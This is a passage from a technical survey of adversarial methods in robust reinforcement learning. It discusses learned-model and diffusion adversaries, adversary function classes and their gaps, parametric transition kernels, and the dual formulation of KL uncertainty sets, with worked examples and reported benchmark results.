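$$\nabla_\phi V=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log\widehat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\Big].$$

The first bracket is positive when a transition is better than expected. Moving against the gradient makes such transitions less likely and worse-than-expected ones more likely. The formula is the usual one for improving a policy, with the next state in place of the action.

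If the set contains the true kernel, the agent's lowest value over the set can't exceed its value in the real environment. In practice, Rigter and colleagues replace the constraint by a penalty with a fixed weight, and the total variation distance by the ordinary fitting loss. The model then minimises

$$\lambda V_\phi-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\widehat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\big],$$

with $\lambda=0.0003$ in most runs. No $\xi$ appears in this formula, so the trained model may lie inside or outside the intended set, and the value it gives is no longer a certified lower bound.

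In a simple example of the method, states and actions are single numbers, higher states bring higher rewards, and actions may range from −1 to 1. The data contain only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, of which 0.3 is the best. An ordinary fitted model extrapolates the upward trend and predicts an excellent next state for actions near 1, so the agent chooses about 1. After 15 rounds of adversarial training, the model still fits the data but predicts poor next states for actions outside the data's range, and the agent settles on about 0.3.

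On 12 robot datasets, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100, RAMBO scored a total of 826, compared with 773 for the best rival and 694 for RAMBO without the adversarial updates. The adversary's benefit depended heavily on the task. It raised the score on one hopper dataset from 47.5 to 92.8 with all else equal, but lowered the score on one dataset for the two-legged walker from 85.0 to 62.1. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings per dataset, including one with the adversary switched off, which did best on 8 of 18 datasets (the original 12 plus six maze tasks). They picked the best setting by testing in the real environment, which true offline learning doesn't allow. With a selection rule that needed only the data, RAMBO's total was 786.

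An adversary that alters a learned model can choose any transition kernel the model's networks can express, including physically impossible ones, such as one where a robot speeds up without a push. This doesn't matter for RAMBO, because its adversary only has to keep the agent away from unfamiliar actions. But the agent's value under such a model is a poor estimate of how much a wrong mass or an icy floor could hurt its performance.

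### Steering a trajectory generator

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also use a learned model but leave its weights alone. Their model is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data by removing a little noise at each of $N$ steps. Here the data are whole trajectories. A second network predicts a trajectory's return $Z$, and at each step $i$ the adversary shifts the generator towards trajectories with a lower return:

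$$\text{mean}_i=\mu_i-c_i\,\Sigma_i\,g_i ,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the generator's own mean and covariance, $g_i$ is the gradient of the predicted return, and $c_i$ sets the strength. The agent then trains on the generated trajectories.

The target is the conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction $\delta$ of trajectories. It equals the lowest expected return that an adversary can cause if it may make any trajectory up to $1/\delta$ times as likely. Suppose the return is 100 with probability 0.8, 40 with probability 0.15 and 0 with probability 0.05, an average of 86. For $\delta=0.1$, the adversary raises the probabilities of 0 and 40 to 0.5 each, which lowers the average to 20.

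The limit applies to the whole trajectory. Doubling the probability of a stumble at three steps makes that trajectory eight times as likely, which a limit of ten allows. Doubling it at a fourth step would make the trajectory sixteen times as likely, which exceeds the limit. As with a KL set, the adversary can't produce anything that has zero probability under the generator.

Foffano and colleagues choose $c_i$ to keep any trajectory from becoming more than $1/\delta$ times as likely. Their formula meets this limit at the centre of the shifted distribution but not in its tail. With a single denoising step and $\delta=0.1$, the limit is 10. The formula shifts a normal distribution by 2.15 standard deviations, which makes an outcome four standard deviations from the original mean, in the harmful direction, about 530 times as likely. The adversary can therefore exceed its limit, and the agent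 may train on rare cases that are worse than intended.

They trained agents with standard physics for 1.5 million steps and compared them with six other methods. With the physics unchanged, the new method had the highest average return on the half-cheetah, the walker and a reaching arm:

| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Reaching arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Diffusion | 3,280 ± 14 | 4,126 ± 247 | 4,358 ± 187 | −3.97 ± 0.13 |
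| The same generator without steering | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,489 ± 457 | −4.48 ± 0.13 |
| M2TD3 | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 | −21.28 ± 5.75 |
| PPO, a standard method with no adversary | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,408 ± 546 | 1,894 ± 349 | −5.17 ± 0.57 |

When Foffano and colleagues changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength, their method matched or beat the others in most cases, though its return still fell under extreme changes. They suspect that the generator stays close to plausible trajectories and seldom produces those that extreme physics would cause, as one would expect from the limit on the adversary.

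The low M2TD3 score on the hopper calls for some caution, because Tanabe and colleagues reported average returns of about 2,500 to 2,700 for M2TD3 on hopper tasks with one or two unknown parameters, after 2 to 4 million steps. The shorter training or a different range of parameters may explain part of the difference.

### A choice among 32 kernels

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its adversary a short list of options. The agent treats simulated patients with advanced prostate cancer. Each month it decides whether to give the drug abiraterone, and it earns a reward of 1 for every month before the tumour grows to 20% above its original size, up to 65 months. Pausing treatment can help because drug-sensitive cells compete with resistant cells and hold them back.

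The strength of this competition and the speed of growth are uncertain, as the estimates come from 32 patients. Xie and colleagues drew 32 pairs of multipliers for the two parameters, which gave 32 kernels. Each month a recurrent network, which carries information over from earlier months, proposes one of them before it sees the treatment decision. The proposal takes effect with probability $\rho$. Otherwise the simulator picks one of the 32 at random, so the weights on the kernels are

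$$(1-\rho)\,\tfrac{1}{32}\mathbf 1+\rho\,q ,$$

where $q$ is the network's choice. This resembles a contamination set, except that the adversary's share must go to a listed kernel and can't send the patient to an arbitrary state. The radius $\rho$ is the expected fraction of months that the adversary controls. In training, the network got four updates for each update of the agent, and both used PPO.

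Xie and colleagues tested each finished policy by training a new adversary against it. The table gives the mean number of months before progression for 1,000 simulated patients. The robust agent was trained with $\rho=0.25$, and the ordinary agent was trained only on the standard model. The clinical rule pauses treatment when a blood marker falls to half its starting value and resumes treatment when the marker returns to its starting value.

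| Test condition | Ordinary agent | Robust agent | Clinical rule | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 50.4 | 48.8 | 29.6 | 15.8 |
| Training kernels, $\rho=0$ | 45.7 | 53.3 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| Training kernels, $\rho=0.25$ | 39.1 | 46.6 | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| Training kernels, $\rho=1$ | 17.5 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| 32 new kernels, $\rho=0$ | 47.3 | 54.2 | 20.2 | 16.8 |
| 32 new kernels, $\rho=1$ | 17.4 | 19.4 | 12.1 | 13.3 |

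In the standard model, the robust agent lasted only 1.6 months less than the non-robust one. But its largest gain on the training kernels, 7.6 months, came at $\rho=0$, where there is no adversary and the kernel varies at random. Much of the benefit may therefore come from variety in training. The study has no agent trained with $\rho=0$, which would separate the effect of variety from that of the adversary. Training against a stronger adversary did help against a strong one in testing. At $\rho=1$, agents trained with $\rho=0.5$ lasted 25.1 months, compared with 23.4 for those trained with $\rho=0.1$.

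The robust agent trained on only 32 kernels, and it had apparently adapted in part to those particular ones. At $\rho=1$, it did 3.9 months worse on new kernels than on the training kernels, and its lead over the ordinary agent shrank from 5.8 months to 1.9. The new kernels were no harsher for the two fixed treatment rules, which both did slightly better on them than on the training kernels.

Xie and colleagues point out that a trained adversary gives only an upper estimate of the robust value. In their results, for example, the mean for the clinical rule on the training kernels rose from 19.04 months at $\rho=0$ to 19.13 at $\rho=0.1$. The true worst case can't rise, because an adversary that controls a tenth of the months could always choose at random. Sampling noise may explain a difference this small, but the adversary evidently gained nothing from its control.

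### Reach, plausibility and access

The options also differ in what the experimenter must be able to do. The table covers only adversaries used to find a policy's worst case. Some attackers instead tamper with the transitions a learner sees during training, so that it learns a bad policy for an unchanged environment, which is a different problem.

| What the adversary alters | Kernels it can reach | Physical plausibility | Access needed |
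|---|---|---|---|
| External forces | Those that bounded pushes at the chosen points can cause | High for pushes and lost grip; only approximate for changes of mass | A simulator that accepts extra forces |
| The agent's action, by takeover | Mixtures of the outcomes of available actions | High for brief loss of control | The action channel only |
| The agent's action, by added noise | Those that a bounded error in the motor command can cause | High for motor faults; poor for changes of mass at high speed | The action channel only |
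| Simulator parameters | One kernel for each parameter vector in the range | High, if the list includes the real error | A simulator with adjustable parameters |
| Weights of a learned model | Any that the networks can express; nearly unrestricted where data are missing | Low away from the data | Recorded transitions and the model's weights |
| Samples from a trajectory generator | Reweighted versions of trajectories that the generator already produces | Moderate; depends on how well the generator fits | Transitions from the training environment, a generator and a return predictor |
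| A choice from a list of kernels | The listed kernels and their mixtures | High for each kernel, lower for sudden switches between them | A simulator that can run every listed kernel |

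## Choosing the adversary's function class and what the choice costs

An adversary that pushes on a robot's foot or sets a pendulum's mass needs a rule for choosing the force or the mass. The function class is the collection of rules it may use, such as constants, linear formulas, or neural networks of a certain size. The uncertainty set defines which transition kernels are possible, but the adversary can produce only those that a rule in its function class generates. If the class can't generate the harmful kernels, a fragile policy will look safe.

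### Three sources of error

The restriction gap and the optimisation gap describe exact expected returns. An experimenter has only $\hat R$, the average return over a finite number of test episodes, which adds a third term:

$$\hat R-\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)=\Delta_{\text{restr}}(\pi)+\Delta_{\text{opt}}(\pi)+\underbrace{\hat R-R(\pi,P_{\hat\nu})}_{\text{sampling error}} .$$

Sampling error can make the measured score too high or too low. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 2. The error averages zero if the experimenter chooses the adversary before the test. But if the experimenter tests ten equally strong adversaries and reports the lowest score, that score will be about 3 too low on average. Testing the chosen adversary again on fresh episodes removes this bias.

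If every adversary in a class $\mathcal N_1$ also belongs to a larger class $\mathcal N_2$, then

$$\min_{\nu\in\mathcal N_1}R(\pi,P_\nu)\ \ge\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal N_2}R(\pi,P_\nu),$$

because the larger class offers every option of the smaller one and possibly a worse one for the agent. With a perfect search, shrinking the class can therefore only raise the return that the adversary finds. With an imperfect search, a small class can still come out ahead. Take a policy with a robust value of 40. The best adversary in a small class might reduce the return to 55, with training reaching 60, while the best in a large class reduces it to 42, with training reaching only 65. The large class has much the smaller restriction gap (2 against 15), but its optimisation gap of 23 more than cancels the advantage.

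### A task with two states

Suppose the agent visits two states, A and B, once each and receives a reward of 10 for each success. The adversary chooses a number $u$ between 0 and 1, which sets the probability of success to $0.9-0.4u$ at A and $0.5+0.4u$ at B. A heavier pendulum might behave like this, because it is harder to swing up but easier to hold steady.

If the adversary uses the same $u$ in both states, the expected return is

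$$10\,(0.9-0.4u)+10\,(0.5+0.4u)=14$$

whatever $u$ it picks. If it chooses separately, it sets $u=1$ at A and $u=0$ at B. Both probabilities fall to 0.5, and the return falls to 10.

A Lipschitz limit gives results between these two. Suppose $u$ is a function of some feature of the state, such as its position, and may change by at most $K$ per unit of that feature. If the features of A and B lie a distance $d$ apart, the two values of $u$ can differ by at most $Kd$, and never by more than 1. The return is $14-4(u_A-u_B)$, so the worst case is

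$$14-4\min(1,Kd).$$

With $Kd=0.5$ this is 12. The result depends on the units of the feature as well as on $K$. Measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies $d$ by 57, so a limit that constrained the adversary may no longer have any effect.

The robust value depends on what $u$ represents. If $u$ is a single unknown mass, the robust value is 14, and an adversary that reaches 10 has used a kernel outside the uncertainty set. If the disturbances at A and B have separate causes, the robust value is 10, and the constant adversary has a restriction gap of 4.

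### Constant, linear, smooth and flexible adversaries

The classes differ more when there are three states in a row, spaced a distance $d$ apart, with the outer two behaving like A and the middle one like B. The return is then $23-4(u_1-u_2+u_3)$. An adversary that chooses each value separately can set them to 1, 0 and 1, which lowers the return to 15. A constant $u$ can lower it only to 19. A linear function of position does no better, even if its values are clipped to the range from 0 to 1, because the middle value always lies between the outer two.

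| Adversary class | Two states | Three states | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant $u$ | 14 | 19 | Harm that needs different values in different states |
| Linear in position | 10 | 19 | Harm that needs $u$ to fall and then rise again |
| Lipschitz-limited, $Kd=0.5$ | 12 | 17 | Sharp changes between similar states |
| Exponential family, one parameter | 10 | 15 | Differences that its features of the next state don't record |
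| Large neural network | 10 | 15 | Anything that depends on information it doesn't receive |
| Separate choice in each state, no memory | 10 | 15 | Weaknesses of agents that learn from the past |

The adversary in the exponential-family row also has only one parameter, but it tilts the outcome probabilities, as the KL worst case does, instead of choosing $u$. If $u$ is nominally 0.5, every state has a success probability of 0.7. Multiplying the odds of failure by 7/3 everywhere lowers all of these probabilities to 0.5, which does as much harm as choosing each state's probability separately. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to an adversary's strength. A designer who believes in one shared cause should make that cause the parameter.

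For the pendulum, a Lipschitz limit determines which masses the adversary can imitate. To make a 1 kg simulator behave like a pendulum of mass $m$ with the same ratio of friction to mass, the adversary must add the torque $w=-(1-1/m)\,T$ to the controller's torque $T$. If the pendulum is heavier than 1 kg, $w$ changes by $1-1/m$ per unit of $T$. A limit of $K=0.5$ on how fast $w$ may change with $T$ therefore allows masses up to 2 kg. A limit of $K=1$ allows any greater mass, provided the adversary can apply enough torque.

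A designer can enforce a Lipschitz limit on a neural network by bounding the spectral norms of its weight matrices. Each matrix stretches the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of its spectral norm, and common activation functions don't stretch it. Three matrices with spectral norms of at most 2 therefore guarantee a Lipschitz constant $K\le2^3=8$. The network's actual Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than this bound, so bounding the norms can rule out adversaries that would have met the limit.

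### What the adversary sees and remembers

The adversary's inputs restrict it as much as its formula does. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, the adversary adds a bounded disturbance to the agent's action after seeing only the state. As with RARL's forces, seeing only the state restricts the adversary only if the agent randomises its actions, but then it can weaken the adversary greatly. If the two states of the earlier example are replaced by two actions that the agent takes with equal probability in a single state, an adversary that sees only the state leaves the expected payoff at 7, while one that also sees the action lowers it to 5. If the uncertainty set is only s-rectangular, though, the second adversary has more freedom than the set allows, because the choice of kernel can't depend on which action the agent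 drew.

Seeing the action can also simplify the function the adversary has to learn. The added torque that makes a 1 kg pendulum with friction 0.01 behave like a 3 kg pendulum with friction 0.3 is $-\tfrac23T-0.09\,\dot\theta$, where $T$ is the controller's torque. With $T$ as an input, a linear adversary with two coefficients reproduces this exactly for every controller. Without $T$, the adversary has to learn $-\tfrac23\pi(s)-0.09\,\dot\theta$, which is as complicated as the controller's policy $\pi$, and relearn it each time the controller changes.

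Giving the adversary memory makes no difference when the policy is stationary and the set is rectangular, but it can when the agent learns during the episode. In the earlier two-kernel task with $\gamma=0.9$, the agent that sticks to whichever action the first outcome favoured earns 3.84 against a fixed kernel and 0 against an adversary that picks a kernel at random on every visit. An adversary with one bit of memory, which records whether the first visit is over, can switch kernels permanently after that visit, so that the agent keeps repeating the wrong action and gets −3.84.

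Vinitsky and colleagues describe a related limit on random adversaries. Many methods draw the adversary's output from a normal distribution at each step. If the spread is small, the agent can counteract the average push, and if it is large, the pushes cancel over time. For example, the average of 100 independent pushes, each with a standard deviation of 1 N, has a standard deviation of only 0.1 N. No such adversary can represent a strong wind that blows all day from either the north or the south. To do that, the adversary would have to choose a direction at the start and remember it, or the trainer would have to draw one of several adversaries for each episode.

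### What universal approximation promises

By a well-known theorem, a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough. Widening a neural adversary can therefore remove the part of the restriction gap that comes from the shape of the function, at least when the most harmful rule is continuous. The theorem doesn't give the required width or guarantee that training will find the right weights. Widening the network also can't supply a missing input or a way of acting on the simulator that the designer left out. For example, a network that pushes a cart with at most 1 N can't reproduce a cart of twice the mass braking from full speed.

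The most harmful rule is often discontinuous as well. In a total variation set, the adversary takes probability from the best next state, so the state it takes from changes abruptly when a different one becomes the best. The KL worst case shifts gradually because tilting depends smoothly on the values. For a pendulum nearly at rest near upright, the most harmful torque pushes away from upright, so its direction reverses at vertical. A network replaces this jump with a steep ramp. If the adversary's torque limit is 1 N·m and the ramp rises by 10 N·m per radian, then at a tilt of 0.01 radians the adversary uses only a tenth of its permitted torque. A good controller keeps the pendulum near upright, so the approximation is worst where the pendulum is most of the time.

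### How small errors in the kernel add up

Suppose the class doesn't contain the worst-case kernel $P^\star$ but contains some $P_\nu$ that comes close to it. How large can the restriction gap be? Let the total variation distance between $P_\nu$ and $P^\star$ be at most $\delta$ for every state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the current state and action. A formula that Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, prove for costs gives the exact difference in return:

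$$R(\pi,P_\nu)-R(\pi,P^\star)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}\big[P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)-P^\star(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,v^\star(s').$$

Here $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ under $P_\nu$, and $v^\star$ is the policy's value function under $P^\star$. The inner sum is the error made in one step. Moving at most $\delta$ of the probability changes the average of $v^\star$ by at most $\delta$ times the difference between its highest and lowest values. Since values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, each inner sum is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The shares $d(s)\pi(a\mid s)$ add up to one, so

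$$\Delta_{\text{restr}}(\pi)\le\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. For $\gamma=0.99$, it is 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is almost uninformative. If rewards also depend on the next state, the factor $\gamma$ in the numerator disappears and the bounds become 1 and 100.

The bound is large because some tasks are this sensitive. Suppose the agent starts in a bad state with reward 0 and, if it escapes, stays forever in a good state with reward 1. The worst-case kernel keeps the agent in the bad state forever, so the robust value is 0. If the adversary must leave a 1% chance of escape at each step, the agent collects about 50 of the possible 100 for $\gamma=0.99$, and 0.83 for $\gamma=0.9$. An adversary with softmax outputs always leaves some chance of escape, though it can make that chance very small.

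A better estimate of the spread of values tightens the bound. For an unrestricted total variation set of radius $\rho$, the robust values of any two states differ by at most $1/\rho$. With $\rho=0.1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this limit lowers the bound from 99 to 9.9.

In a deterministic simulator, the total variation bound is useless, because even changing the mass from 3 kg to 2.99 kg moves the transition distribution by the maximum distance of 1 in almost every state. The same argument gives a usable bound with the Wasserstein distance. If $P_\nu$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $P^\star$ everywhere and $v^\star$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, the bound is $\gamma L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $L=6$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 0.6.

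A slope of 6 is plausible. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) compares neighbouring samples from trained agents to estimate how quickly a drone controller's estimated value changes. It reports about 6.0 per unit of standardised distance in normal conditions and 5.6 with an adversary. Such estimates can be too low because the steepest point may lie between samples. In a balancing task, for example, the value can drop sharply at the tilt beyond which the motor can no longer recover.

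### Kernels with a few parameters

A table of all transition probabilities has no restriction gap, but it becomes unmanageable quickly. With 500 states and 50 actions it has 12.5 million entries. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, proposed a smaller adversary modelled on the KL worst case:

$$P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp\!\big(\theta^{\top}\phi(s')/\lambda(s,a)\big)}{\sum_x P_0(x\mid s,a)\,\exp\!\big(\theta^{\top}\phi(x)/\lambda(s,a)\big)} .$$

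The vector $\phi(s')$ holds the features of the next state, and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. The product $\theta^{\top}\phi(s')$ replaces the negative of the next state's value, so the adversary favours next states whose features indicate low value. The temperature $\lambda(s,a)$ sets how strongly the adversary tilts the next-state probabilities for each state and action. In the large example, this reduces the adversary's parameters to 25,000 temperatures and one weight per feature.

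The restriction gap now depends on the features. For the earlier action, which leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the exact worst case within a KL divergence of 0.0645 has a value of 6.58. If the adversary's only feature marks the state worth 0, it can lower the value to 6.74. If its only feature marks the state worth 6, it can lower the value only to 7.36.

Good features aren't enough if the reward depends on the next state. The exact KL worst case then tilts by $r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$, and $\theta^{\top}\phi(s')$ can't represent a reward that varies with the state, action and next state together. Wang, Ho and Petrik allow costs of this form, so in some of their problems the adversary misses the worst case whatever features it uses.

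They also limit how far the adversary's parameters can be from a chosen centre, but the same distance can change the kernel by very different amounts. If $\theta^{\top}\phi(s')$ equals the negative of the value, a temperature of 10 gives the worst case of 6.58. Halving the temperature to 5 raises the KL divergence from 0.0645 to about 0.31 and lowers the value to about 5.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extend the idea in two ways. They replace the table of temperatures with a linear function of state-action features, so the number of parameters no longer depends on the number of states. The designer has to keep this function positive, because a negative temperature would make the adversary help the agent. For continuous states they use a mixture of normal distributions,

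$$s'\sim\sum_{m}\omega_m\,\mathcal N\big(\eta_m^{\top}\zeta(s,a),\,\sigma_m^2\big),$$

where $\zeta(s,a)$ holds features of the state and action. The adversary may change the weights $\omega_m$ within confidence intervals and move each vector $\eta_m$ within a set distance of its nominal value.

The pendulum shows both the appeal and the danger of the second kernel. Over a time step of 0.02 s, the next velocity is a linear function of $\sin\theta$, $\dot\theta$ and $T$, so one normal distribution with a small variance can represent every mass and rod length. Raising the mass from 1 kg to 3 kg lowers the coefficient of $T$ from 0.02 to about 0.0067 and changes little else. A distance limit of 0.0134 is just large enough to allow this change, but it also lets the adversary raise the coefficient of $\dot\theta$ from 0.9998 to about 1.013. Without gravity or the motor, the pendulum's speed would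 then nearly double every second, which no value of mass or friction could cause.

The strongest convergence guarantees in these two papers cover full tables of probabilities. For a convex rectangular set, Wang, Ho and Petrik prove that repeated gradient steps on the table reach the worst case, because any kernel short of it still has a direction that makes things noticeably worse for the agent. Wang, Xu and colleagues improve the rate. Their method, mirror ascent, needs at most

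$$\frac{M+1}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon}$$

steps for an accuracy of $\epsilon$, if the step size is large enough. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but it can enter through $M$, which measures how unevenly the agent visits states relative to where episodes start. With uniformly random starts, $M$ can be as large as the number of states. With infinitely large steps the method becomes the robust Bellman recursion.

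These guarantees don't extend to the parametric kernels. Since all state-action pairs share the weights $\theta$, the set of kernels is no longer rectangular and needn't be convex. Wang, Xu and colleagues guarantee only a local optimum for the version that learns from sampled episodes. In an inventory problem, Wang, Ho and Petrik found that policies trained with the parametric adversary had a much better worst-case return than policies trained without one. The adversary is therefore useful for training, but the comparison doesn't measure how far the worst case it finds is from the exact one.

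### Two ways to search a coupled set

A small set of shared parameters can also be the engineer's honest description of the uncertainty. The class is then the whole uncertainty set and there is no restriction gap, but finding the worst parameters may be hard. Li, Kuhn and Sutter offer two methods for sets in which every transition probability is a linear function of the parameters, plus a constant. (The exponential family and most neural networks don't qualify.)

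The first, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to gradient descent on the return:

$$\xi\leftarrow\operatorname{Proj}_{\Xi}\Big(\xi-\eta\,\nabla_\xi R(\pi,P_\xi)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;z\Big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The projection returns the parameters to the permitted set $\Xi$ after each step. The noise lets the search leave a local minimum, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. Over a long run with small steps, the search visits each $\xi$ with a probability roughly proportional to $e^{-\beta R(\pi,P_\xi)}$, so for large $\beta$ it spends most of its time near the worst parameters. On average, it reaches the global worst case to any accuracy, but the number of steps that guarantees this grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

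The second method, conservative policy iteration, uses no noise. At each round it computes how the return responds to small changes in each transition probability and finds the kernel in the set that would be worst if this response stayed constant. It then moves part of the way towards that kernel, and stops when the predicted gain is at most $\epsilon$. This takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, and the kernel $\hat P$ it returns satisfies

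$$R(\pi,\hat P)-\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\ \le\ C\,(2\epsilon+\delta_{\mathcal P}).$$

The factor $C$ measures how much the adversary can change how often the agent visits each state. The number $\delta_{\mathcal P}$ measures non-rectangularity. It is the largest difference, at any kernel in $\mathcal P$, between the best predicted gain over the smallest s-rectangular set containing $\mathcal P$ and the best predicted gain over $\mathcal P$ itself, so it is zero when $\mathcal P$ is s-rectangular. The proof also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other under every kernel in the enclosing s-rectangular set.

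In the two-state task with a shared $u$, the enclosing set permits a gain of 4 and the true set permits none, so $\delta_{\mathcal P}=4$. The adversary can't change how often the agent visits A or B, so $C=1$. (The task doesn't meet the reachability condition, but the arithmetic is the same.) The search stops at 14, which is the robust value, while the bound only guarantees that the robust value is at least 10, the value with separate choices. The proof bounds the distance to the worst case over the enclosing set, so solving the enclosing problem by dynamic programming always gives a lower limit at least as tight. The search is still useful alongside the enclosing problem, because the robust value must lie between their answers.

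Li and colleagues tried both the Langevin method and conservative policy iteration on a grid of 25 cells in which the agent moved at random. With a rectangular set, their results agreed. With a coupled set of small or moderate radius, conservative policy iteration found a milder worst case than the Langevin method, which suggests that it had stopped at a local optimum. On grids of four cells, the difference was as much as 80%. The Langevin method was also faster, although it was supposed to be slow. It took between 310 and 430 seconds at the four radii with reported times, compared with between 500 and 1,950 seconds for conservative policy iteration.

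The Langevin method succeeded on a problem with 2,400 parameters in 100 steps, which an exponential guarantee can't explain. The step-count bound for Wang, Ho and Petrik's method is also a poor guide to practice. Li and colleagues calculated that it would require more than $10^{18}$ steps on a rectangular problem with 100 states. They stopped the method when its progress became very small, and its answers were still within 2.5% of those from conservative policy iteration.

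Both groups put a policy-learning loop around their adversaries and claim that it finds the best robust policy even for coupled sets. Kitamura and colleagues give a three-state counterexample in which a bad policy performs better than all nearby policies, so the claim can't hold for coupled sets in general. The results on finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy don't depend on that claim.

### Experiments on capacity and smoothness

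To measure a restriction gap directly, one would hold the policy, the limits and the training effort fixed, enlarge the adversary's class, and see how far the return falls. Vinitsky and colleagues come fairly close to this by comparing one adversary with several. They expected a larger population to represent more varied dynamics, but with diminishing benefits, because each adversary would get fewer training steps. Adding adversaries would then narrow the restriction gap but widen the optimisation gap. However, their setup also changes what the agent trains against, so a better policy doesn't by itself show that the worst case was closer to the true one.

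There seems to be no recent experiment that varies only the adversary's Lipschitz constant $K$. The drone study measured the smoothness of the reward, the dynamics and the estimated value, but not of the adversary. The figure of 12 in the two-state task is calculated, and nobody yet knows how much a typical smoothness limit understates the worst case on a simulated robot. An experimenter could find out with little compute by freezing one trained policy and training adversaries against it with several values of $K$. If the return keeps falling as $K$ grows, the limit is preventing the adversary from finding worse cases. If the return levels off, either the limit has stopped mattering or training can no longer make use of the extra freedom.

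### Restricting the adversary on purpose

A restricted adversary may be a better choice than a stronger one, partly because its perturbations can be more realistic. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that attacks limited to a few parameters often produce more plausible changes in the dynamics than an adversary that acts freely at every step.

Restricting the adversary also avoids needless caution. Li and colleagues give the example of an operator who must decide when to repair a machine that wears out, using transition probabilities estimated from records. Replacing the natural coupled set with the smallest s-rectangular set around it raised the real cost of the resulting policies by up to 30%, and using the smallest sa-rectangular set raised it by up to 60%. Li and colleagues take these figures from an earlier paper that Kuhn co-wrote. Knowing that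 certain transitions are impossible and that others have equal probabilities cut the number of unknowns to five, and after 500 observations the robust policy cost 6.02, against 5.98 for the best policy under the true kernel.

The restriction can also come from statistics. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a policy's long-run average reward from one recorded trajectory. Their adversary has a single budget for the whole kernel, and a change counts in proportion to how often the data contain the state and action concerned, so the adversary can alter rarely seen transitions much more than common ones. The budget measures divergence in the opposite direction from the KL sets described earlier, so it allows transitions that are missing from the data. They prove that, as the trajectory grows, no other estimate with as low a risk of overestimating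 the reward is less pessimistic. The set is coupled, and they search it with the Langevin method.

One argument for limiting the adversary is training stability. Like Pinto and colleagues, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* warns that an overly aggressive adversary can make the task unsolvable, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from. Training against one that is too weak adds little robustness.

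Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared agents trained against the strongest adversary with ordinary agents on four simulated robots. Their adversary altered observations instead of transitions. Without attacks, the adversarially trained agents received 32% less reward than ordinary agents on the hopper and 72% less on the half-cheetah. Under the worst of six attacks, they received far more, for instance 1,001 on the hopper compared with 79 for ordinary agents.

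In the theory behind this study, the adversary may make only changes that leave the best action the same, so both kinds of training have the same ideal policy. Li, Lv and colleagues therefore attribute the lost return to the training process. The strongest adversary creates many mediocre policies that no small change improves, and the agent gets stuck at one of them. They report that adjusting the adversary's strength during training gave better returns both with and without attacks. A transition adversary may cause a similar problem, but some of the return lost to it may be unavoidable, because the best policy for a 3 kg pendulum can differ from the best one for a 1 kg pendulum.

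A restriction adopted for stability during training should not be used in the final test. If the real disturbances at A and B are independent, an agent may well learn more from an adversary with $Kd=0.5$ than from an unrestricted one. But testing the agent against the restricted adversary would give a value of 12, while its robust value is 10.

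## Replacing the explicit adversary by dual variables, resampling or regularisers

A restricted adversary makes a policy look safer than it is. For KL sets and several others, one can calculate the worst case without searching over transition kernels, though errors in that calculation can make the policy look less safe than it is.

### The dual of the KL problem

Take one state-action pair with nominal distribution $p$, next-state values $v$ and radius $\rho$. Let $q$ be any distribution within the limit and $\eta$ any positive number. Since $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)-\rho$ is then zero or negative, adding a multiple of it can only lower the expected value:

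$$\sum_{s'}q(s')v(s')\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}q(s')v(s')+\frac1\eta\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)-\rho\big).$$

Now drop the limit and minimise the right-hand side over all distributions. The minimum is at the exponentially tilted distribution $q_\eta$, which is proportional to $p\,e^{-\eta v}$. Substituting it gives

$$g(\eta)=-\frac1\eta\log\sum_{s'}p(s')\,e^{-\eta v(s')}-\frac{\rho}{\eta}.$$

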